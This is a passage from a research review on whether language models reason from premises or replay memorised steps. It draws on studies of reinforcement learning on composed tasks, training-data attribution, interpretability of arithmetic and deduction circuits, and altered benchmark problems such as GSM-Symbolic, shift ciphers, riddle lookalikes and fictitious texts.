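Reinforcement learning on combined problems can fail if the model has never seen a combination before. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that learned two kinds of calculation and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations. They improved only if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two.

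*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. After a warm-up on composed examples, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is

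1 − (1 − q)^G

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of being correct, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is about 1.6%. Nearly every group of attempts therefore contains only wrong answers, which give the model nothing to learn from. A few composed examples raise q enough for training to begin. A higher starting q may also explain why Yuan and colleagues, who started from a large pretrained model, had more success.

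### Building longer steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar to see what reinforcement learning adds. Each rule in the grammar replaces a string of letters with a single letter, such as dff with b, or does the reverse. The model first learned from random sequences of these replacements. During reinforcement learning, it then practised reducing a long string to a given letter. The reward depended only on whether the trace was properly formatted and ended on the right letter, so a trace with invalid replacements could still earn it.

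The researchers limited each trace to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems with 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

The model did this by combining rules into longer steps. For example, if ae becomes c and bc becomes a, then bae can become a in a single step. The model also learned to apply two independent rules at once. It had never seen either kind of step in training, but a program could verify that both kinds followed from the rules.

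The model first got better at applying single rules and later began combining them into larger steps. By the end of training, most of the combined steps it used were ones it had used before. These steps had become learned patterns, but they were valid, and the model had assembled them from smaller parts.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also reinforced any invalid steps those attempts contained. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Training makes that kind of step more common if

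k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. If an invalid step appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, the difference is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Reinforcement learning then discourages the step, while fine-tuning on the two successes would teach it. This protects validity only if invalid steps fail more often than valid ones, which may be why the same kind of reward made traces less valid in some of the maze experiments.

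In the artificial grammar, each combined step is a fixed string that the model could have memorised. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, using logical circuits with new variable names in each problem. They first taught the model to simplify one element at a time, then applied reinforcement learning. On four levels of problems too long to solve one element at a time, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions included at least one valid combined step. When tested on a kind of simplification that its training had never demonstrated or required, the model also used it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

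This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into new ones. The 256-token limit makes the gain look larger, since the model couldn't solve some problems only because their single-step solutions were too long. But the combined steps were valid, and at least in the circuits the model could apply them to new cases.

When Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining data, the model developed few combined steps unless the data often contained several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions wasn't enough if they were more scattered. Reinforcement learning could turn short sequences into longer steps, but only if the model had already learned those sequences from its training text.

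## Tracing steps to training text and to internal computation

Experiments with altered training data show what a model can learn, but not where the steps in an existing model's traces came from. To investigate the source of a step, researchers can search the training corpus for text that may have influenced it, or examine the activity inside the network as the model writes it.

Searches of training text link some wrong steps to phrases that are common in it. They also suggest that models reasoning through simple maths problems draw more on general procedures than on stored solutions. Studies of internal activity show that models can use stated facts and rules to choose a step, but they mostly analyse cases where changing a premise had already changed the model's output.

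### Comparing each token with the corpus

A phrase common in training text may lead a model to write a step that the problem doesn't support. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases with STIM, which scores each token of a trace. They applied it to a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 because few other capable models have a pretraining corpus that outsiders can search.

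For each token x, STIM takes the 20 tokens that had the highest probability at that point. It then checks whether the more probable candidates are also the ones that occur more often with the surrounding text in the corpus. It does this for three sources:

- The local score uses the words just before x. Let w be the longest stretch of these words that appears in the corpus with x directly after it. The score depends on how often each candidate follows w.
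- The long-range score uses the problem. It takes the five tokens of the problem that most influenced x and counts how often each candidate occurs together with them.
- The mid-range score uses the trace so far. It finds the shortest opening part of the trace after which the model writes x even without the problem, takes the five most influential tokens from that part, and counts in the same way.

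With p as the full text before x, f as frequency in the corpus, and S as a set of five influential tokens, the scores are

local = ρ(P(xᵢ | p), f(w, xᵢ))

long-range = ρ(P(xᵢ | p), f(S_problem, xᵢ))

mid-range = ρ(P(xᵢ | p), f(S_trace, xᵢ))

where xᵢ runs over the 20 candidates. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If four candidates rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by probability and 2, 1, 3, 4 by frequency, ρ is 0.8.

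In one trace, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list of fruit, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. "Appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the corpus, so the model may have taken the number from that phrase rather than from the list.

### When problems become unusual

Li and colleagues used four tasks, each in a usual and an unusual version. The unusual versions of the GSM8K word problems, and of the formulas taken from their solutions, had larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers. The unusual version of the counting task had rarer fruit or longer lists. The last task was normally to capitalise a book title, but the unusual version was to capitalise only the first letter of the last word.

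For each version, the researchers took 200 traces with wrong answers. A model trained to grade reasoning steps found the first faulty step, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it. The table gives, in percent, the tested model's accuracy when it wrote a trace, followed by the share of wrong tokens for which each source scored highest.

| Task | Version | Accuracy | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
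|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Usual | 82.0 | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| Word problems | Unusual | 25.6 | 47.4 | 29.9 | 22.7 |
| Formulas | Usual | 89.8 | 51.7 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Formulas | Unusual | 39.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 30.4 |
| Counting | Usual | 43.1 | 52.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Counting | Unusual | 19.2 | 66.3 | 20.7 | 13.0 |
| Capitalising | Usual | 26.7 | 64.7 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Capitalising | Unusual | 53.1 | 64.9 | 18.5 | 16.6 |

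Li and colleagues conclude that local memorisation causes as many as 67% of the wrong tokens. The table doesn't support this. The 67% shows only how often the local source scored highest of the three compared, and one of them has to score highest even if all three scores are low and the mistake had another cause.

A better test is whether wrong tokens score higher than the other tokens in the same step. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. For word problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. So the scores do help identify wrong tokens. But the wrong tokens in a calculation are probably mostly numbers, so comparing them with the other numbers in the step would show more clearly whether frequent phrases cause the errors.

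In three of the four tasks, scores were higher on the unusual versions. Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on the usual versions, but lower scores on the unusual versions. The differences were small, at least in a smaller OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In that model, the average on the usual versions was 0.392 for correct steps and 0.356 for wrong ones. On the unusual versions, it was 0.443 for correct steps and 0.468 for wrong ones.

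We would expect this reversal if the model tends towards frequent continuations, which are often right for ordinary problems and wrong for altered ones. However, a high score doesn't prove copying. After "3 + 4 =", the token "7" is likely to be the most frequent continuation, but it is also the correct sum, so a model that adds correctly would get a high score too. The unusual versions were also harder as well as rarer. A model that can't work out a long binary sum still has to write something, and it may write a common phrase. The frequent phrase would then be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

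### Estimating which documents mattered

STIM counts words that occur together, so it can miss a document that teaches a method in different words. In an earlier study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to look for such documents.

The direct way to measure a document's influence on a trace would be to remove the document from the training data, train the model again and see how much the trace's probability changes. This would take one full training run per document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

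I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f measures how well the model predicts the trace. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) describes how training on document x would push the parameters, and ∇f(θ) describes how sensitive the prediction of the trace is to each parameter. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far such a push moves the parameters. A document gets a high score if training on it would make the trace more probable.

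Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents for each of 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For the reasoning questions, the models had to do two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line between two points, or solve a linear equation.

Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others as well, even though the questions used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found such correlations in three of the four combinations of model and task, but hardly any between factual questions, where each answer relied on its own set of documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, so similar wording can't explain the whole effect. Some of it seemed to come from the format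 of the steps.

For the slope questions, the top 100 documents often contained the method. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, and another was an exam question about the formula

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Documents of this kind appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

The researchers also searched the top 500 documents for answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one, even though they counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

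This contrast is weaker than it looks because answers to the reasoning questions were also rare in the rest of the sample. A search of other documents found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and equations, it found three steps in total. The arithmetic results are fair evidence that the smaller model didn't depend on stored results, but the absence of answers for the other two tasks is only weak evidence of this. The researchers examined only a sample of 5 million pretraining documents and left out fine-tuning, where many models get most of their worked solutions.

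### Recipe or general procedure

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models use a generalisable strategy and don't just retrieve answers. For these simple problems, the evidence makes it unlikely that the models mainly copied finished solutions, but it doesn't show whether they follow the premises.

A model could recognise that a problem asks for a slope and insert the coordinates of the two points into the slope formula, in which case the premises determine its steps. Or it could write the formula whenever it sees two points, even when the question asks for the distance between them. A model could learn either behaviour from the same documents, and both produce the same trace on every slope question in the study. Distinguishing them would require questions that look like slope problems but need different steps.

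Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, tested more directly whether general procedures help reasoning models. They broke up existing traces into 32 million short procedures, each describing how to solve one kind of subproblem without the detailed calculations. They then inserted a procedure for a related subproblem early in the trace for a new problem and let the model continue.

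Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, this improved accuracy by an average of 19.5% over the same models without help. Part of the gain came from generating many attempts and selecting the shorter ones. The improvement over a baseline that also did this was 8.9%. The models could therefore apply a general method to a particular problem, at least when the method was in their context. The experiment doesn't show which methods they had learned from training.

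### Checking the estimates

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. They also require the Hessian, which is too big to compute for a large model, so researchers use an approximation.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, therefore tested whether the method finds the right text in cases where researchers already know it. They trained one GPT-2 model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a certain property removed, such as a grammatical pattern or a particular fact. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good method should rank them highly.

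High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property itself. How often they contained it depended on the property, the size of the model and the approximation. A document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the text in question. So some of the documents that Ruis and colleagues found may have mattered for their layout or notation rather than for the procedure they contain.

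The test included no reasoning traces, and its models were much smaller. In their own earlier check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a set of fine-tuning data and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The rankings therefore help identify which documents matter as a group, but are less reliable for explaining why a single document matters.

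Later work has extended the method. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) estimates the influence of both whole examples and single tokens, such as "wait", in fine-tuning data. In a version of LLaMA3-8B trained on both mathematics and code, the most useful examples for mathematics mostly came from the mathematics data, but code helped too. Ruis and colleagues had likewise found that code was overrepresented among the documents that influenced mathematical traces. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links training data to parts of the network instead of to outputs, and changes the data to check that it affects how those parts form.

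### Arithmetic by many small rules

Even if we knew every document that influenced a step, we wouldn't know how the network computes it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained models complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any reasoning. They used activation patching, the same technique researchers used to show that small models store intermediate values in arithmetic problems.

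When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Other layers, from about the middle of the network onwards, produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all numbers in that range more probable. Another kind activates when the first number is even. The answer comes from several rules combined. For example, if other neurons favour results ending in 8, the two rules together favour 158, 168 and 178, and further rules can then make 158 the most probable.

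Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints from different stages of training, the rules were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic.

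The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics" and concludes that the models neither use a proper algorithm nor recall each sum. The rules respond to the numbers in the prompt, so the models aren't replaying learned steps. But the rules' combined effect isn't guaranteed to be right, and on some problems they gave the correct answer too little support.

Choosing a step in a written trace is separate from executing it. A model might correctly derive from a word problem that it must subtract 68 from 226, then use a bag of heuristics to get 158, and the trace would still be valid. All the models in this study represent a number such as 226 as one token. A model might compute differently if its tokens were single digits or if it wrote out carried digits.

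### Two paths to one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a comparable mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model with 30 million features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features affect one another. They then tested the resulting diagrams by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

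The model explained its sum of 36 + 59 by the schoolbook method of carrying digits, but it actually used two parallel paths. One added approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the explanation differs from the computation because the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

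The last-digit feature was also active in text that contains no sum. In citations to the journal *Polymer*, the volume number determines the year, so a model can predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active there. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model can therefore use the same operation in very different contexts.

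The model could also take two steps without writing the first. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step, but a more direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active. The model can evidently use both derivation and a shortcut in the same answer.

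These are selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model also only approximates the original. The examples show that such mechanisms exist but don't establish that they are typical.

### Deduction without a written trace

The Dallas example relies on facts the model had learned in training. Two studies from 2026 examine problems in which the prompt states the facts. The first, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues), used prompts that amount to "A is true, B is false, C = (not A or not B), C is". The model had to answer immediately. C is true here, but would be false if B were true.

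The researchers paired each problem with a version in which they had changed one fact so that the answer changed too. Qwen3-8B answered both versions correctly in 75.4% of the pairs when the facts came first, but in only 53.9% when the formula came first, so the order of the premises mattered here too. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered both correctly in only 35% to 40% of the pairs, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

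Chen and colleagues tested which layers use which information by replacing the activity for each part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the final question in the late ones. This sequence was the same whether the facts came before or after the formula, so the model wasn't just processing the text in the order given.

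On harder problems, the stated truth values also kept a direct effect in the late layers. Chen and colleagues measured this by running the model on an altered version of a problem and restoring a fact's original value in those layers. Across problem types, the effect correlated moderately with difficulty (0.45 on average). This is evidence that the model doesn't ignore the premises. But the problems involved only one or two steps, so the result doesn't show how a longer deduction would work.

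### Choosing premises and rules in a trace

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models that do write their steps. The prompt listed facts, numbered rules and a few solved examples in a fixed format. Each step of the trace named one or more established facts, the number of the rule to apply and the new fact.

Most tokens in such a trace are easy to predict because they belong to the format. The models were least certain about which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. A derivation depends on the premises at these points.

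The researchers then made pairs of prompts that required different tokens at one of these points. In the letter problem, for example, they could move the content of rule 2, "if B then C", to rule 5. The trace should then name rule 5 where it had named rule 2. Let Δ be the model's preference for "2" over "5", measured before conversion to probabilities. If the researchers run the altered prompt but copy the activity of certain attention heads from the original run, the share of the preference they recover is

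sufficiency = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered)

If Δ is 4 for the original prompt, −2 for the altered one and 3.4 after copying, the sufficiency is (3.4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.9.

For each kind of decision, about 3% of the heads were enough to restore nearly all of the model's preference when it chose a fact or a rule, and roughly 60% to 85% of the preference when it decided whether to add another fact. The same heads also worked with two more natural styles of trace. Reading the facts and rules from the prompt depended on heads in earlier layers and was spread over more of the network.

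When the researchers switched off about 3% of the heads, selected from all three groups, the share of correct steps on their own problems fell to almost zero. Switching off the same number of random heads reduced it far less. Without the selected heads, the models could still write traces in the right format, but the steps no longer followed from the premises. The parts of the network that produce a derivation's format are therefore at least partly separate from those that determine its content.

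Setting a head's output to zero puts the network in an unusual state, which may have caused some of the damage. Accuracy on MMLU also fell, though less, so the heads aren't used only for deduction.

Nguyen and colleagues also found heads that respond to the order of steps in the solved examples. Several facts are often available at once, and the examples used either the oldest first (breadth-first search) or the newest first (depth-first search). The effect of these heads was weaker and varied between models. A trace can therefore depend on both the premises, which determine which steps are possible, and a copied pattern, which helps determine which step comes next.

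### From short problems to long traces

It is uncertain whether these mechanisms also govern the long traces of reasoning models, which try several approaches and correct themselves. These models may make some decisions before such a trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written a token. Altering that state reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often justified the new decision.

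Whether to call a tool is a single choice that a model may be able to make from the prompt alone, and an early choice can still depend on what the prompt says. A long proof, by contrast, may need written steps, though some of their content may also be present inside the network. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that when placeholders replaced the steps, a model's deeper layers still represented the missing content. The written text and the internal computation can therefore overlap, and studying only one of them may give the wrong impression of how much it contributes.

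How researchers chose their examples also limits what the deduction studies can show. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs that the model had answered correctly in both versions, and Nguyen and colleagues discarded pairs in which the altered premise had little effect on the model's preference. This selection makes sense for finding the components that use the premises, but it removes the cases in which a model ignored the change and continued with a familiar step. Measuring how often that happens requires tests that count every answer, including wrong ones.

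## Altered versions of familiar problems, and problems nobody had solved

If a model replays learned steps, it should go wrong on a problem that looks familiar but needs different steps. A model that depends on stored solutions should also fail on problems that nobody has solved, because its training text contains no solution to replay.

Altered problems mislead models, but how often depends on the model and the alteration. The results on unsolved problems are clearer. In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which they couldn't have done by recalling finished solutions.

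### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, turned their names and numbers into variables, and generated 50 new versions of each. The solution method stays the same, so a model that works from the premises should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals. The researchers tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

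Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of new versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

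Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that chance alone would produce variation of this size. If a model solves each problem with probability p, its number of correct answers in a set of N problems has a standard deviation of

√(N p (1 − p))

With N = 100 and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so the best and worst of 50 sets would typically lie about 18 points apart. The models' scores varied less than this, probably because every set used the same 100 templates.

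Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new versions could contain larger numbers. In the template shown in the paper, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. They used Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at addition to estimate that the larger numbers would lower its score on this template by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8B, the estimate was only 0.8 points.

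In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem solves it every time, whatever the names in it. If o is the original problem and x a version with new names, a true reasoner should satisfy

P(x correct | o correct) = 1 and P(x correct | o wrong) = 0

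Gemma2-9B didn't meet this standard. That makes it unreliable, but a model that derives its steps and sometimes makes mistakes would also fail the test. Its written calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, all four would be right about 96% of the time at the original rate and 93% at the new one. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for 2 or 3 of the 8 points the model lost.

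Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. To test the effect of large numbers, they added up the logarithms of all the whole numbers n in a problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

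A problem with the numbers 20 and 500 has γ = log₁₀(20) + log₁₀(500) ≈ 1.3 + 2.7 = 4. After accounting for γ, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, it also stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats, two in prose and two in Python code.

One hundred original problems are too few to reveal a small drop in a single model, so a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. But small drops on problems with larger numbers are weak evidence of replay.

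It is a clearer sign of recall when a model still gives the old answer after a number in the problem has changed. As described earlier, a version of DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did this in English, though less often when it wrote a trace. Liu and colleagues found the same difference in ten other languages. In Japanese, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer to 47% of the altered problems without a trace and to 26% with one.

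### Five small kiwis

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from adding a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table compares accuracy (in percent) on the ordinary new versions and on versions with such a clause.

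| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

These drops are too large for chance or arithmetic to explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models turn each statement into an operation because they learned from problems in which every number matters. For example, the models often treated a "discount" as a multiplication, whatever the context.

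That habit would be a learned pattern that still uses the premises, because a model that simply repeated the usual solution would have ignored the detail about the small kiwis and got the right answer. In a further test, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, so a model could have answered correctly by copying their method. Some models still did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot.

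Subtracting the small kiwis may also be reasonable, since people don't usually mention irrelevant details. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examines this possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released the problems with extra clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117.

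On the full set, accuracy dropped by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 accepted problems, it dropped by 0 to 2 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. A second judge, Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with the first judge's 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of the original result. However, a language model, GPT-5.5, chose which problems to keep, and it may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models. For example, it rejected a clause stating how much the same bags held last season, which most readers would probably ignore in a question about this season.

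Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study either. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices. Prices were 10% lower last year, and the question is how much he should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview reduced the prices by 10% and answered $261.90.

The kiwi error comes from using a premise too readily, but in another experiment models seemed not to need premises that made sense. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 multiple-choice science questions, each with two facts that together imply the answer. Shuffling the words within each fact hardly changed the models' accuracy, although they could rarely restore the original sentences when asked. Removing the answer's keywords from the facts, along with the words that connect them, lowered the larger LLaMA 2 model's score from 90%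 to 75%. The models had apparently learned the shortcut of choosing the option whose words appear in the facts.

### Decoding a cipher letter by letter

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers, a task whose most familiar version is also its hardest. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. One can decode a shift of k by moving each letter back k places or forward 26 − k places, whichever is shorter, so a shift of 13 requires the most moves. It is also by far the most common shift on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

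The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B seven-letter strings at all 25 shifts and asked them to decode one letter at a time. The answers ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Three influences on the models' answers would leave different patterns:

- If a model moves each letter place by place and sometimes slips, accuracy should fall as the number of moves grows.
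- If it relies on memory, accuracy should be highest at the familiar shift of 13.
- If it favours probable text, it should do better when the answer is a common word.

For the pattern from slips, suppose that each move succeeds with probability r. A seven-letter string then comes out right with probability

r^(7m), where m = min(k, 26 − k)

With r = 0.99, this gives 93% for a shift of 1, 43% for a shift of 12 and 40% for a shift of 13.

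All three patterns appeared. GPT-4's accuracy fell from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12, then recovered towards 25. It spiked at 13, where accuracy would have been lowest if slips were the only influence. GPT-4 was also much more accurate on common words than on nonsense. It scored zero at most shifts without a reasoning trace and averaged 32% with one. On an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, it was almost perfect, so it could do the calculation but didn't apply it reliably to letters.

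The table shows how GPT-4's decoded letters and final answers compared, for 100 strings of each kind.

| Shift | Correct answer is | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | a common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13 | nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

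At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 of the common words correctly but only 26 of the nonsense strings. For 55 of those 70 words, its trace contained at least one wrong letter. This can happen when a model decodes the letters S, T, A and Z and then writes the more probable word "STAY".

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 19 nonsense strings correctly despite wrong letters in its trace. At a shift of 4, it did so only once. Guessing a probable word can't explain these correct answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised the shift-13 cipher from its training data, so it could also go directly from the coded text to the answer.

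GPT-4 still needed the letters in its trace. When instructed to write asterisks instead, it was only about as accurate as it was without a trace. A single answer could therefore depend on step-by-step decoding, a memorised cipher and a preference for familiar words. These results come from one task and three models from 2023 and 2024, so the balance among these factors may be quite different in newer models.

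### Riddles without the trick

A riddle with a well-known answer is a good test of replay, because a small edit can make that answer wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 30 riddles with a lookalike that has a literal answer. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which works because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the lookalike they catch four fish, so there are four people.

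The researchers asked nine models each question ten times and gave 100 adults a few questions each. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the lookalikes, while people got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the lookalikes right. In 90.8% of their errors on lookalikes, the models treated the question as if it contained a trick.

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 43% higher for the riddle and 24% lower for its lookalike. This is good evidence of replay, because general ability or practice with riddles should have helped with both versions.

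The table gives the results for four of the models, in percent. The last column is the share of riddles that the model completed almost word for word.

| Model | Riddles | Lookalikes | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, but Gemini did far better on altered versions of them. So a model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly.

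None of the models used extended reasoning in this study. The prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, which gave them little chance to check their first idea. Written reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's accuracy on the line problems described earlier, so it might also help with lookalikes. Some lookalikes are also odd questions. The answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", but a reader might reasonably expect a joke.

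### Invented people and dates

The lookalikes change which method gives the right answer, whereas *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the method the same and makes the subject unfamiliar. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent. For example, if an accident has 14 casualties, the numbers of injured and dead add up to 14.

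A model that bases its answers on the text should do equally well on both versions. The open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did almost equally well on both at every reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Real texts (%) | Fictitious texts (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

The difference was statistically significant at every level of reasoning effort. At medium effort, the share of wrong answers rose from 5.75% to 10.10%, so the model made about three quarters more errors on fictitious texts.

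Recalled answers account for very few of these errors. When the nine tested models failed a reasoning question about a fictitious text, they gave the answer from the real text only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Among questions whose answer changes with the names and numbers, GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points of accuracy both when it had to reason from the text and when it only had to find a statement in it. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from reading unfamiliar material rather than from reasoning.

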